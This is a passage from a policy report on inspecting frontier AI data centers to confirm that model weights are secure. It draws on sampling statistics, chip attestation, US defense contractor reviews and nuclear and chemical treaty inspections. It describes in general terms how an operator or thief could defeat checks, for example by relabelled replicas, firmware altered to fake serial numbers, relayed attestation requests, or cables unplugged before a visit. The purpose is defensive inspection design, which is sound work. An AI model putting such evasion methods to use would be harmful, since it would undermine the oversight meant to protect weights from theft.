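The one-minute estimate is also optimistic for some devices. Drives often slide out of the front of a server, but accelerators and network cards are usually inside, and reading their labels means switching off the machine and opening it. The operator will reasonably refuse to do this during a training run. The inspector can instead look inside machines that are already open for repair, or have a technician read the serial numbers electronically and then compare a few with the printed labels.

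Checking whole racks saves walking, but it can miss altered devices that are grouped together. Suppose the 100,000 devices are in 1,250 racks of 80, and all 100 altered devices are in two racks. Checking every device in 37 racks covers 2,960 devices, which looks like enough, but the chance of choosing at least one of those two racks is only about 6 percent. The inspector should instead check two or three devices in every rack.

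When the threat is a single device, checking everything in a small, important area is better. If the operator keeps its stored checkpoints on 500 drives in one room, a pair of inspectors can check them all in a little over eight hours. The network cards in machines that connect to the outside are another small group worth checking completely. A random sample can then cover the rest of the hall.

### Devices that look right

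These figures assume that the inspector recognizes an altered device on sight. If the inspector notices only one in ten of the altered devices examined, the sample of 2,950 has a 26 percent chance of exposing the tampering, and the inspector would have to check about 29,500 devices to get back to 95 percent. If the inspector notices only one in a hundred, even checking all 100,000 gives a 63 percent chance, and if the alteration is invisible, the chance is zero.

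Labels are easy to fake. In March 2026, US prosecutors alleged that three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro had diverted AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia (US Department of Justice, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). To hide that the servers were gone, they allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses for Super Micro's own auditors. Before an inspection by the US Commerce Department, one of the three and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove serial number stickers and put them on the replicas and their boxes. A surveillance camera recorded them. Ting-Wei Sun, the alleged fixer, pleaded guilty in October (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies the charges.

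If the allegations are true, the people who prepared the replicas expected inspectors to read the stickers and not switch anything on. Such a trick would be much harder in a working data hall, where a replica uses no power and doesn't respond to the network. It could still work in the storeroom, so the inspector should choose a few spare servers and have a technician start them. (START gave inspectors the right to check for the opposite trick, a real missile that the host had declared to be a training model.)

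A thief who wanted weights would more likely replace a real drive with another working one and copy the label. The replacement has its own serial number stored in its electronics, which a technician can read and compare with the label. To make the two match, the thief would have to change the replacement's firmware.

Altered firmware leaves no visible trace on the device. A technician can ask for the version number, but malicious firmware can report the version it replaced. Some hidden implants are easier to detect. An inspector may find an extra part on a circuit board by comparing the board with a photograph of a sound one, and an X-ray may show a chip inside a cable's connector. But a change to the circuits inside an accelerator would pass both checks. The sampling formula therefore works worst for the alterations a skilled spy would choose.

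### What attestation adds

With cryptographic attestation, the inspector relies on a signed report from the chip instead of a visual check. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip and publishes a matching public key. The inspector sends the chip a random number. The chip computes a fingerprint of its firmware, then uses the secret key to sign the fingerprint and the random number together. The inspector verifies the signature with the public key and looks up the fingerprint in a list of approved firmware. The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old report.

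If every device supported attestation, the inspector would hardly need to sample, because a request takes seconds and a program can send thousands at once. Attestation would also expose replicas and ordinary counterfeits, which don't have a valid key.

The method depends on the key staying secret, because anyone who extracts it can sign a genuine-looking report for an altered or missing chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats key extraction as the main security problem with having chips report their own location, and warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Attestation on today's chips is therefore more reliable against careless operators and ordinary criminals than against a major intelligence service.

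Both sides also have to trust the manufacturer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for features built into chips, and notes that insecure chips may need replacing. A Chinese inspector at an American data center would have to believe that the American chip designer had not given its own government a copy of the keys. American inspectors would have the same worry about Chinese chips.

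Even an accurate report covers only what the chip measures, so an implant in a cable or on the board next to the chip doesn't change the fingerprint. Cables and many older components can't produce a report. A valid report also doesn't show that the chip is in the rack in front of the inspector, since the operator could pass the request to a chip elsewhere. A simple check is to unplug the device and see whether the reports stop, at least on a machine that isn't in use.

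Better hardware will take years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling AI hardware and found that the ones most needed to verify treaties are the least mature. For mechanisms built into chips, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough chips have them. If work started now, the earliest date would be 2032.

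Ansari argues for hardware that shows signs of tampering rather than hardware that nobody can tamper with. That is reasonable for limits on training, because an inspector who finds a broken enclosure a month later can still stop an illegal training run or demand an explanation. It is less reassuring for weights, because a thief may have had a copy for a month by then. The risk of detection would still deter an operator who could lose its license, but that threat doesn't apply to a foreign spy.

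### Taking devices apart

A laboratory can look for changes to a chip that neither an inspector nor attestation would detect. Technicians remove the packaging, strip the chip layer by layer, photograph the circuits and compare them with the design. This destroys the chip, so it is practical only for small samples.

Destroying 29 devices gives a 95 percent chance of catching an alteration that affects one device in ten, but only about a 3 percent chance if the alteration affects one in a thousand. Destructive testing therefore suits a search for factory tampering, which could affect a whole batch, but not a search for an implant in one server. At an assumed price of $30,000 per accelerator, destroying the 2,950 needed to detect an alteration affecting 100 devices would cost nearly $90 million.

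The laboratory also needs a reference to compare the photographs with, but manufacturers keep their chip designs secret. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip layout against its design as an open research problem. Without the design, technicians can compare chips from the data center with chips of the same model bought anonymously elsewhere. A difference would be a serious finding, but a match would not rule out the same alteration in all of them.

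A used drive may contain the weights, so an inspector who took one away for testing could be removing what the license is supposed to protect. The inspector should instead choose unused spares from the operator's storeroom for the laboratory to test, and anything that has held weights should stay on site. Testing spares will not show whether someone altered a drive after installing it.

### How far a complete count goes

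START limited missiles, so confirming the declared count came close to confirming that the host was keeping to the limit. Counting the drives in a data center gives much weaker evidence that the weights are safe, because every device can still be genuine, listed and in its proper slot after someone has copied the weights over the network.

A failed count, like a failed alarm test, is much stronger evidence than a correct one. If a drive that held a checkpoint is missing and nobody can explain why, the operator has lost control of something that may contain the whole model. The inspector doesn't have to prove theft to report that the operator failed to protect the weights. After a correct count, the inspector should report something narrower, such as "all 500 drives in the checkpoint room were present and their printed and electronic serial numbers matched."

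The inventory becomes more useful on the second visit, when the inspector can compare the new list with last year's to see which devices changed. Each change should have a repair ticket, a delivery record for the new part and a record of what happened to the old one. In a hall that replaces 3,000 devices a year, a network card that appeared without paperwork would stand out. But a card that someone installed in March and removed in May might be on neither list. To catch that, the inspector would need evidence from between the visits, such as seals on the servers or camera footage of the racks.

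## Routine security reviews of US defense contractors: what a schedule finds

Guards, cables and drives stay secure between inspections only if the operator runs a security program all year. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the US Defense Department, reviews such programs at private companies that handle classified information. It oversees more than 12,500 facilities and 5,500 classified computer systems, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Frontier AI developers are mostly private companies too, so DCSA's results give some idea of what a scheduled review would find at one.

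### From self-inspection to rating

The contractor does much of the checking before DCSA arrives. *§ 117.7 Procedures*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires each contractor to inspect itself formally at least once a year and write a report. A senior manager must certify to DCSA that the company has corrected the problems it found. The company keeps the report until DCSA finishes its next review, so the report can't expire before the inspector returns, as records can under the SCIF rules.

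One DCSA representative can review a small facility in a day if no classified material is kept there. Large facilities take longer, and specialists join the team if classified computer systems need checking.

Most of the review consists of interviews with staff. DCSA (2021) calls these its primary means of reviewing a company's internal processes, because they reveal whether people follow the written procedures. Reviewers can also ask for security and personnel records, and can examine every area and container the contractor controls. For computer systems, the specialists start from documents in which the contractor describes its security controls, and these can make security look better than it is. One participant in GAO's focus groups said that when reviewers returned to sites after the pandemic, they found many unfinished tasks, including software patches.

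The review ends in one of five ratings: superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. DCSA's *Introduction to the Security Rating Score* (2024) explains how the rating is calculated. Reviewers first decide whether the facility is in "general conformity", which means they found no critical or systemic vulnerability and nothing that threatens the facility's clearance. A critical vulnerability is one through which secrets have leaked or could leak at any moment.

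A facility in general conformity starts with 100 points, enough for a satisfactory rating. It can earn up to 60 more by meeting 20 criteria, such as reporting violations promptly (5 points) and carrying out effective self-inspections (5 points). A commendable rating requires 131 points and a superior rating requires 151. Companies can download the scoring tool and grade themselves before a review.

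DCSA should check a facility again within 120 days of a marginal rating and within 30 days of an unsatisfactory one. It can bar a company from new classified contracts until the company fixes a problem, and revoke its clearance if it refuses. An inspectorate for AI data centers could copy the ban on new contracts, which puts pressure on a company without stopping its current work.

### Frequency and notice

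The federal rule sets no fixed interval between reviews. DCSA decides how often to review each facility based on risk, but a Defense Department manual sets a baseline of one review every 12 months for facilities that hold classified material or have certain foreign ownership arrangements, and every 18 months for the rest. DCSA generally gives notice but may arrive unannounced. DCSA's *Security Review* also defines a short-notice review, with 24 to 72 hours' warning, for facilities that show "indicators".

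Contractors have objected to surprise visits. The Federal Register's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM); Amendment* (2023) contains a proposal to allow them only when secrets may be in imminent danger, after a commenter complained that the rule gave no guidelines. The proposal would also limit ordinary reviews to one every 12 months. As of July 2026, the rule included neither change. Under the first, DCSA would need a reason to suspect a company before making a surprise visit, so a company that hid its weaknesses well would be unlikely to receive one.

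### What the reviews found in 2025

In fiscal year 2025, DCSA completed 4,634 security reviews, according to GAO, slightly fewer than the 4,692 of the year before.

DCSA also had 815 security violations on record during the year. A violation is an incident that could reasonably have exposed classified information. Nearly 60 percent were "data spills", in which classified information was found on an unclassified system, according to Executive Gov's *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight* (2026). The equivalent at an AI company would be a model checkpoint found on a researcher's laptop.

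Contractors reported most of these violations themselves. An inspector who visits every year or two is unlikely to be there when someone emails the wrong file, but the company's own staff may notice within hours. A license for AI training should therefore require operators to report incidents. But a defense contractor that promptly reports a data spill can earn points for it, while an AI company that reports a possible leak of weights might lose its license and alarm several governments. Operators will report such leaks only if the penalty for concealing one is clearly worse than the consequences of reporting it.

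DCSA defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. At the end of September 2025, 1,032 were still open.

| Category | Open vulnerabilities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 231 | Faults in the insider threat procedures |
| Training and briefings | 204 | Missing refresher training |
| Access to classified information | 162 | Inaccurate records of who has access |
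| Reporting | 137 | Suspicious contacts that nobody reported |
| Computer system security | 111 | A poor plan for containing a data spill |
| Ten other categories | 187 | Safeguarding, subcontracting |

The total of 1,032 covers only weaknesses open on one date, so dividing it by the number of reviews would be misleading. If a weakness stays open for two to three months on average, reviewers find roughly 4,000 to 6,000 a year, or about one per review.

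The first four categories, which mostly concern paperwork and staff habits, make up 71 percent of the total. Scheduled visits are good at finding these faults, because an operator can't train 200 people the evening before and would have to forge the certificates to hide the lapse. Computer systems account for only 11 percent. That may be because many facilities have no classified systems, but written procedures are also easier to check than firewalls. An AI inspectorate staffed mainly by experts in reading procedures would probably find a similar mix of faults.

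### Why 99 percent can pass

DCSA's web page *Security Review & Rating Process* reports that 99 percent of facilities are in general conformity. This could mean that contractors are careful with secrets, which they have a strong motive to be, since losing a clearance means losing the contracts that depend on it. It could also mean that reviewers miss most problems. About 1 percent of facilities fall short if reviewers recognize every one that does, but the share is about 10 percent if they recognize only one in ten.

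The passing grade is also fairly easy to reach. A facility can have an isolated serious vulnerability, meaning a weakness through which secrets might leak, and still be in general conformity. DCSA's scoring chart even includes a satisfactory rating, worth 90 points, for facilities that are not in general conformity. This standard would be too lenient for model weights, because a thief may need only one weakness to steal them.

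A second team would provide better evidence by reviewing a sample of facilities without seeing the first team's results. Suppose the first team finds 30 weaknesses, the second finds 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team found half of the weaknesses on the second team's list, which suggests that it found about half of all the weaknesses. The estimated total is therefore 30 × 20 / 10 = 60, of which the two teams together found 40. The real total is probably higher, because a weakness that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other.

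Another test is to plant harmless faults, such as an unlisted dummy drive, and count how many the reviewers find. DCSA could also look up the last rating of every facility that later turned out to have lost secrets. If most had recently passed, the reviews are missing the weaknesses that lead to losses.

DCSA oversees some facilities remotely. One regional employee said of those that came back to the regional offices that "every one of them is a mess". This is the closest GAO's audit comes to a second look. The comment suggests weak detection, but it is one person's account, and the facilities that came back may not have been typical.

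Self-inspections have the same ambiguity as pass rates. In six of GAO's 12 focus groups, DCSA staff said that a poor self-inspection usually means they will find problems. Some had seen reports that companies had plainly "pencil whipped", or filled in without checking anything. As at Y-12, a clean self-assessment is weak evidence of security. A reviewer can still learn from one by comparing it with what the visit finds. If a large, complicated site reports no faults, its staff probably didn't look for any.

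### What a year's delay costs

DCSA officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year a review is delayed, and that risk compounds over time. GAO does not give the method behind the figure, the number of facilities or the period it covers.

The figure may reflect steady accumulation rather than compounding. If new weaknesses appear at a steady rate and only reviews remove them, a facility reviewed after two years will have twice as many as one reviewed after one year. That doubling is in the middle of DCSA's range.

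The comparison may also be unfair, because DCSA chooses which reviews to postpone. If it postpones reviews of small companies with part-time security officers, those companies might have had more weaknesses anyway. Delaying randomly chosen reviews by six months would settle this. Staff in 10 of the 12 focus groups agreed that long gaps raise the risk, so the direction of the effect is believable, but the number is not a sound basis for setting an inspection interval.

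### Too few reviewers

DCSA had 479 people working on industrial security in 2025. Of these, 329 worked in the field, or about one for every 38 facilities. The field staff had grown by only 3 percent since 2021. In 2023 the agency proposed adding 436 people, but as of September 2025 the Pentagon office that oversees it had adopted none of the agency's options, citing a lack of data.

In fiscal year 2023, DCSA completed 3,618 of the 9,611 facility reviews due, or 38 percent. If the same number had been due in 2025, the share would have been about 48 percent, though GAO's April 2026 summary still puts it at under 40 percent. At the 2025 pace, the average facility gets a review every 2.7 years.

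The Defense Department is revising its review timelines. Longer intervals would raise the share of required reviews that DCSA completes, even if DCSA made no more visits. An international body should therefore publish both the average time between visits and the share of reviews completed on time.

DCSA is also using more remote reviews for facilities that keep no classified material on site. It planned to increase them from 100 in fiscal year 2025 to between 800 and 1,200 in 2026, with eight people borrowed from the regions. If those eight did all the extra work, each would have to finish a review every two or three working days. Remote reviews make some sense where there is nothing on site to inspect, but they would make much less sense for a data center that holds weights. In eight focus groups, DCSA staff called on-site reviews critical for finding violations.

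### Looking for insiders

Contractors must run an insider threat program, which gathers signs that an employee may be misusing access. In half of the focus groups, DCSA staff said many of these programs don't work well. One described a five-person company whose program consisted of its employees looking at each other.

A visitor to an AI data center could check vetting records to see whether the operator screened each person before granting access and followed up when something changed. Cleared US contractors are subject to continuous vetting, in which automated checks raise alerts about employees. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison 2026) reports complaints that unresolved alerts delay people's moves to new jobs. An inspector should ask how many alerts are open, how old they are, and whether the employees involved still have access to the weights.

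Access lists are easier to judge. The inspector can ask why each person needs access and when they last used it. Shortening the list helps even if nobody can tell who is disloyal. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being recruited by a thief in a given year, the chance that at least one is recruited that year is 26 percent for a list of 300 people and 6 percent for a list of 60.

Interviews can show whether staff know how to report concerns about a colleague and whether they believe anything would happen if they did. The federal rule requires contractors to arrange private interviews, but DCSA organizes them through the company's security officer. Drawing names from the access list on the day of the interviews would be better, because the operator would have no time to coach anyone.

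None of this can rule out that an employee works for a thief. Vetting can detect only what has left a trace, and a person who was honest when hired may take a bribe two years later. A spy can also answer questions calmly. Even an implausibly good interviewer might suspect only 80 percent of spies, and also 5 percent of honest people. In a staff of 500 with one spy, that interviewer would suspect about 25 honest employees and miss the spy one time in five. The inspector can still report that the operator screened everyone on the list and limited what each person could do alone.

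Inspectors can be insider threats too. According to a transcript published by the National Archives (2026), Julius Rosenberg was working as an inspector for the US Army Signal Corps when he stole the plans for the proximity fuze, a secret wartime device, for the Soviet Union. Vetting files would be especially valuable to a dishonest inspector, because a foreign intelligence service could use records of employees' debts to choose whom to approach. The operator could redact the personal details and show only the dates and results of each check.

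### Few sites, harder questions

An international inspectorate would have far fewer sites than DCSA. With 40 licensed data centers and 40 inspectors, five teams of eight could visit every site twice a year for two weeks at a time, leaving each team 20 weeks a year for preparation and analysis. The inspectorate would not need a system like DCSA's, which scores facilities on 17 risk indicators to decide which to visit.

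Finding the 40 inspectors would be harder. Someone on each team has to understand network equipment and firmware well enough to notice when an operator's explanation is wrong. AI companies will want to hire the same people, and an inspector who hopes to work for the operator later has a reason to be lenient.

DCSA's reviewers also advise the companies they rate, and the agency describes the process as collaborative. This works reasonably well when the agency and the company both want to keep foreign spies out. Staff in six focus groups said that regular contact between reviews lowers risk. But a reviewer who recommended a control last year may be reluctant to call it inadequate this year. An international body could keep its advisers and inspectors separate, which would also make its findings easier for a rival government to accept.

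With so few sites, the pass rate would be even less informative than DCSA's. Even if all 40 data centers passed and the inspectors never missed anything, each site could still have had a 7 percent chance of failure. Planting faults would be a quicker way to measure how well the inspectors detect them. If inspectors found 24 of 30 planted faults in a year, their true detection rate for faults of that kind would probably lie between 61 and 92 percent.

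## Nuclear and chemical inspections at short notice: how much warning matters

DCSA usually tells a contractor when its reviewers are coming. Nuclear and chemical inspectors can sometimes demand entry within hours, because a government with a secret weapons program would use a longer notice period to hide the evidence. The treaties that authorize these inspections also set out how inspectors can work at sites containing secrets they aren't allowed to see.

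### Three kinds of short notice

The shortest notice applies at plants that enrich uranium. These plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. The centrifuges are connected in groups called cascades, which can make either fuel for power stations or material for a bomb. In 1983 the countries with centrifuge technology agreed with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and its European counterpart, Euratom, that operators would let inspectors into the cascade halls within two hours, during either a routine inspection or an unannounced visit. The negotiators expected 4 to 12 such visits a year at plants of up to moderate size. By 2006 the IAEA was making 6 to 10 outside its scheduled inspections, according to *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006).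 A later Los Alamos document, *Uranium Enrichment Safeguards*, still lists this access among the IAEA's measures.

The Additional Protocol supplements a country's nuclear inspection agreement and was in force in 144 states by June 2025 (IAEA, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*, 2025). It gives inspectors "complementary access" to places that routine inspections don't cover, often to look for undeclared activity. The British text requires 24 hours' written notice with reasons (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, 2024). Inspectors already visiting a site for another inspection can ask for access to other places there at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. They may enter only during working hours unless the government agrees otherwise.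 An AI inspectorate should not accept the working-hours rule, because intruders can come at night, as they did at Y-12, where they arrived at 4:20 in the morning.

The IAEA used complementary access 140 times in 2017 and 183 times in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. These visits made up 5 to 6 percent of its field verifications in those years. The agency still carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

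The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further on paper, because any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory, declared or not. Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), the inspected country learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. From the landing, it has up to 36 hours to bring the team to the edge of the site and up to 108 hours to let it in. An undeclared site can therefore have five days between the warning and the first inspector's entry. For most declared sites, the limits add up to 39 hours. The inspection itself can last up to 84 hours.

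| Arrangement | Notice period | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Access to centrifuge halls | Up to 2 hours | 6 to 10 unannounced visits per plant per year (2006) |
| Complementary access | 24 hours, or 2 hours during another inspection | 183 worldwide in 2018 |
| Challenge inspection | Up to 5 days if the team lands 12 hours after the warning | Never |

The rules for vehicles leaving a challenged site make some sense for drums of chemicals but would be especially weak at a data center, where an employee could walk out with the weights on a drive. The host doesn't have to start recording departing vehicles until 12 hours after the team lands, which is a full day after the warning. Inspectors may then search those vehicles, within limits, but not people or their private cars.

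No country has ever requested a challenge inspection. Cuba has accused the United States of breaking the convention at its Guantanamo Bay base but has never requested an inspection there. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe that countries don't request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. They propose that an AI treaty let anomalies in computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

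For model weights, a jump in the amount of data leaving the protected network could trigger an inspection. But an operator that knows the threshold can stay below it, and someone has to measure the traffic honestly. Routine random visits to every licensed data center are a simpler way to avoid the political problem, because a visit then doesn't imply that anyone suspects the operator.

### What an operator can hide in time

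A known weakness will still be there when the inspector arrives only if concealing it takes longer than the notice period. The table applies this to four weaknesses in a data center.

| Weakness | Concealment time | After a month's notice | After a day's notice | After two hours' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wall without steel mesh | Months | Still there | Still there | Still there |
| Too few guards | Days, to hire more | Hidden | Still there | Still there |
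| A forbidden cable | Minutes | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| A firewall rule that lets data out | Seconds | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

Cutting the notice from a month to a day helps expose the missing guards because the operator no longer has time to hire more. It can still call in off-duty guards or borrow some from another site overnight, but two hours' notice would make that much harder.

Even two hours' notice gives the operator far more time than it needs to disconnect the cable. An inspector who arrives unannounced still has to pass the gate, and if the guards take 30 minutes to check passports and give a safety briefing, the operator has had 30 minutes' notice. One inspector should therefore go straight to the room where outside lines enter the building while the rest of the team deals with the formalities. Even that inspector would arrive too late to catch the firewall rule, because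 the operator can change it before anyone could walk to the room.

Sometimes a hidden weakness leaves traces. Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow has a cascade that is easy to modify for higher enrichment, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of May 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024). In January 2023, after Iran failed to declare a change there, the IAEA detected uranium particles enriched to nearly 84 percent, which is close to weapons grade. Changing the cascade back would not have removed those particles. The nearest equivalent in a data center is a network device's change log, so the inspector should first ask for every change since the notice arrived. For example, if an administrator deleted a firewall rule ten minutes after the notice, the inspector will want to know what traffic the rule allowed.

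Boyer and colleagues suggest that the IAEA could switch on cameras at an enrichment plant when it announces a random inspection, to record any attempt to remove undeclared uranium cylinders before inspectors reach them. A data center could have similar cameras over the cables that cross its boundary. Operators might accept these more readily than permanent cameras because they would film for only a few hours at a time.

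An operator can only hide weaknesses it knows about. A maintenance line that a supplier installed and everyone forgot could still be in place when inspectors arrive, even after a month's notice, so announced visits are better at finding carelessness than deliberate cheating.

The operator may also learn of a visit before the formal notice. If inspectors had to apply for a visa each time, the application would reveal the visit weeks ahead. The UK's agreement with the IAEA avoids this by requiring multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. Hotel bookings can also reveal a visit.

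Governments also use the notice period for legitimate preparation. The US Code of Federal Regulations allows an advance team to help a location prepare for complementary access, partly by identifying technology that inspectors should not see. An AI company would want the same help, but a day's notice to cover its secrets would also give it time to unplug a cable it didn't want inspectors to find.

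### How many visits it takes

Short notice is no use if nobody visits while the weakness exists. Suppose inspectors come at random times, k times a year on average, and a weakness lasts L years. The average number of visits during the weakness is kL, and the chance of no visit at all is e^(−kL). The chance that at least one visit falls within the weakness is therefore

1 − e^(−kL)

| How long it lasts | Two visits a year | Twelve visits a year |
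|---|---|---|
| Six months | 63% | 99.8% |
| One month | 15% | 63% |
| One week | 4% | 21% |
| 27 minutes | 0.01% | 0.06% |

The last row shows the time needed to copy two terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Random visits will almost never interrupt a theft, but they have a fair chance of finding a weakness that goes unfixed for months.

Nuclear inspectors face a milder version of this problem. Boyer and colleagues considered an operator that secretly uses part of a plant's capacity and needs 19 days to make a significant quantity of undeclared low-enriched uranium. They calculated that the IAEA would need 13 random inspections a year for a 50 percent chance of arriving during those 19 days. Their formula assumes a fixed number of visits but gives nearly the same answer as the one above. For the more dangerous highly enriched uranium, Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (*Gas Centrifuge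 Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues*, 2010) concluded that unannounced inspections are workable only if production takes about 20 to 30 days. Production is likely to take that long only in small plants.

The inspector also has to recognize the fault. If an inspector who is present recognizes it with probability q, the chance that k visits a year will find a fault lasting L years falls to 1 − e^(−qkL). With two visits a year and q at one half, the chance is 39 percent for a fault that lasts six months and 8 percent for one that lasts a month. Planting harmless faults is one way to estimate q. If the operator knows about a fault and can hide it within the notice period, q is close to zero, and extra visits barely help.

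The formula depends on the operator being unable to predict the dates. If the rules allow exactly two visits a year and both have happened by May, the operator knows that no more will come until January. Each date should therefore be independent of the earlier ones, even though some sites will then go a whole year without a random visit. With an average of two visits a year, about 14 percent of sites would get none, or five or six out of 40. One guaranteed announced visit a year would ensure that even these sites are inspected. The IAEA also considers better randomization key to effective and efficient inspection.

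### Declaring first, checking later

Some nuclear fuel plants use a system called a mailbox to make random inspections more useful. Every day the operator enters the plant's status into a tamper-resistant computer, without knowing whether inspectors will come. Inspectors arrive at random, open the mailbox and check that day's entry.

A data center could report to a mailbox each morning how many guards it has on each shift, which cameras are broken and which outside links are active. If it reported nine guards for a shift and the inspector counts 14 that afternoon, somebody has called in extra guards. The reports would not stop an operator from unplugging an undeclared cable before an inspection, but a false report that omitted the cable would make it harder to claim later that it was an oversight.

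Operators using mailboxes also agree to keep certain items on site for a set time, so that inspectors have a chance to see them. Boyer and colleagues calculated that an enrichment plant would need to hold each cylinder for 20 days if it received ten random inspections a year, but only 11 days if it received 18.

A data center could hold failed storage drives in the same way. With two random visits a year, a drive kept in a locked store for six months has a 63 percent chance of being there during at least one visit. However, the store would accumulate drives that may still contain readable weights. For drives that have held a full checkpoint, prompt destruction in front of two witnesses is probably safer.

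### Whether surprise finds more

A randomized trial in Danish hospitals found no evidence that unannounced inspections find more problems than announced ones. Ehlers and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced Versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, randomly assigned 12 public hospitals to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. Inspectors checked each hospital against 113 indicators of quality and safety. The two groups' rates of non-compliance differed by only 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

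This is good evidence that surprise does not always help, since random assignment makes it unlikely that one group simply contained better hospitals. It is weaker evidence about data centers. The hospitals had volunteered, and they had less reason to deceive an inspector than an operator who could lose its license. Many hospital standards also concern procedures and habits. Faults in these, like a badly built wall, are hard to fix before an announced visit, so notice makes little difference.

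An AI inspectorate could test how much warning matters by giving a month's notice of half its visits, chosen at random, and no notice of the rest. It should compare the results separately for faults that a site can hide quickly and faults that take longer to hide. If surprise visits found no more missing guards or forbidden network links than announced visits did, the inspectorate could avoid the trouble of making surprise visits.

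### Managed access, step by step

Under managed access, inspectors check a particular point while the host protects unrelated secrets. In a challenge inspection it works like this:

1. The host briefs the team, gives it a map and points out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection.
2. The team writes an inspection plan listing the areas it wants to enter.
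3. The two sides negotiate how far the inspectors may go in each place and what they may do there. The inspectors should start with the least intrusive method that could work.
4. The host removes papers, covers equipment and logs off computers. It can also have the inspectors choose a set number of rooms to enter instead of opening all of them.
5. Where the host has limited access, it must make every reasonable effort to show that it isn't hiding a violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.
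6. The inspectors report what they found and how much access they had. The host can ask them to keep confidential details that are unrelated to chemical weapons out of the final report.

Suppose an inspector wants to check that a data center's boundary room has only the declared outside links. The operator says 40 cabinets contain equipment it considers secret. It covers the screens and the labels that would reveal its suppliers, but leaves every cable and port visible. The two sides agree that the inspector may choose ten of the cabinets to open. If one cabinet conceals a forbidden device, the inspector has a 25 percent chance of choosing it, and if two do, the chance of finding at least one is 44 percent. For the other 30 cabinets, the operator would have to offer something else, such as proof that no cable leads from them to an outside line.

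Managed access is harder to apply to weights than to chemicals. A chemical inspector rarely needs to see what is on a computer, so the host can cover the computer without hiding anything relevant. In a data center, the inspector is there to check the computers and their security. The details an operator most wants to hide, such as sensor positions or firewall settings, may be the ones that determine whether the weights are safe.

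### The inspector as a security risk

Operators can object that inspections would help thieves. An inspector could remember how quickly the guards respond, or which firmware the encryptors run. Baker and colleagues accept that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information, and pay particular attention to the theft of models, data and code. Wasil and colleagues note that countries may also see on-site inspections as intrusive.

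The inspectorate's files may be a greater danger than any one inspector's memory, because a thief who broke into its offices could find a list of unrepaired weaknesses at every licensed data center. Inspectors could leave the details in a safe at each site and take away only a summary, though headquarters would then find it harder to check their work or compare sites.

Operators and governments have several ways to reduce the risk, but each one makes the inspection less reliable.

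Shrouding hides the layout and the choice of equipment. It could also hide a forbidden device, so the inspector has to report the shrouded part of the room as unchecked.

Escorts can stop an inspector from touching a machine or wandering off. Under the Additional Protocol, the host can insist on escorts as long as they don't delay the inspectors. But an escort can also steer the team toward the best-kept part of the hall or warn colleagues that the team is coming, and technicians may say less with a company representative listening. The inspectors should choose the route themselves and occasionally split into two groups.

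Vetting reduces the chance that an inspector works for someone trying to steal the weights. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of both the accusing and the accused country from a challenge inspection team. In the nuclear system, the UK has three months to reject a proposed inspector. Using fewer inspectors also reduces the risk. If each inspector had a 1 percent chance of being a spy, a team of ten would have about a 10 percent chance of including a spy, compared with 3 percent for a team of three. But a smaller team can check less, and a government could use its veto to keep out the inspectors most likely to find something.

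Pay makes vetting harder. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons inspectorate limits its staff to seven years of service. With a similar limit for AI, inspectors who knew the security of many data centers would regularly leave and need new jobs.

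Pass-or-fail reports reveal the least information. For enrichment plants, Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues describe monitoring equipment that would send the IAEA only a colored status signal each day, from green to red. This would keep sensitive data at the plant, but inspectors would have no data to show that the equipment had done its checks. A green signal from a data center's firewall would have the same problem. The operator could store the full results under a joint seal, to be opened on the next visit. By then, some details would be out of date and less useful to a thief.

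The objection is a good reason to limit what inspectors see and keep, but not to refuse inspections altogether. A large data center already admits many outside technicians, often carrying tools, and inspectors would add few people to that number. Inspectors may still be more dangerous than technicians if a hostile government has trained them, so the operator is right to want escorts.

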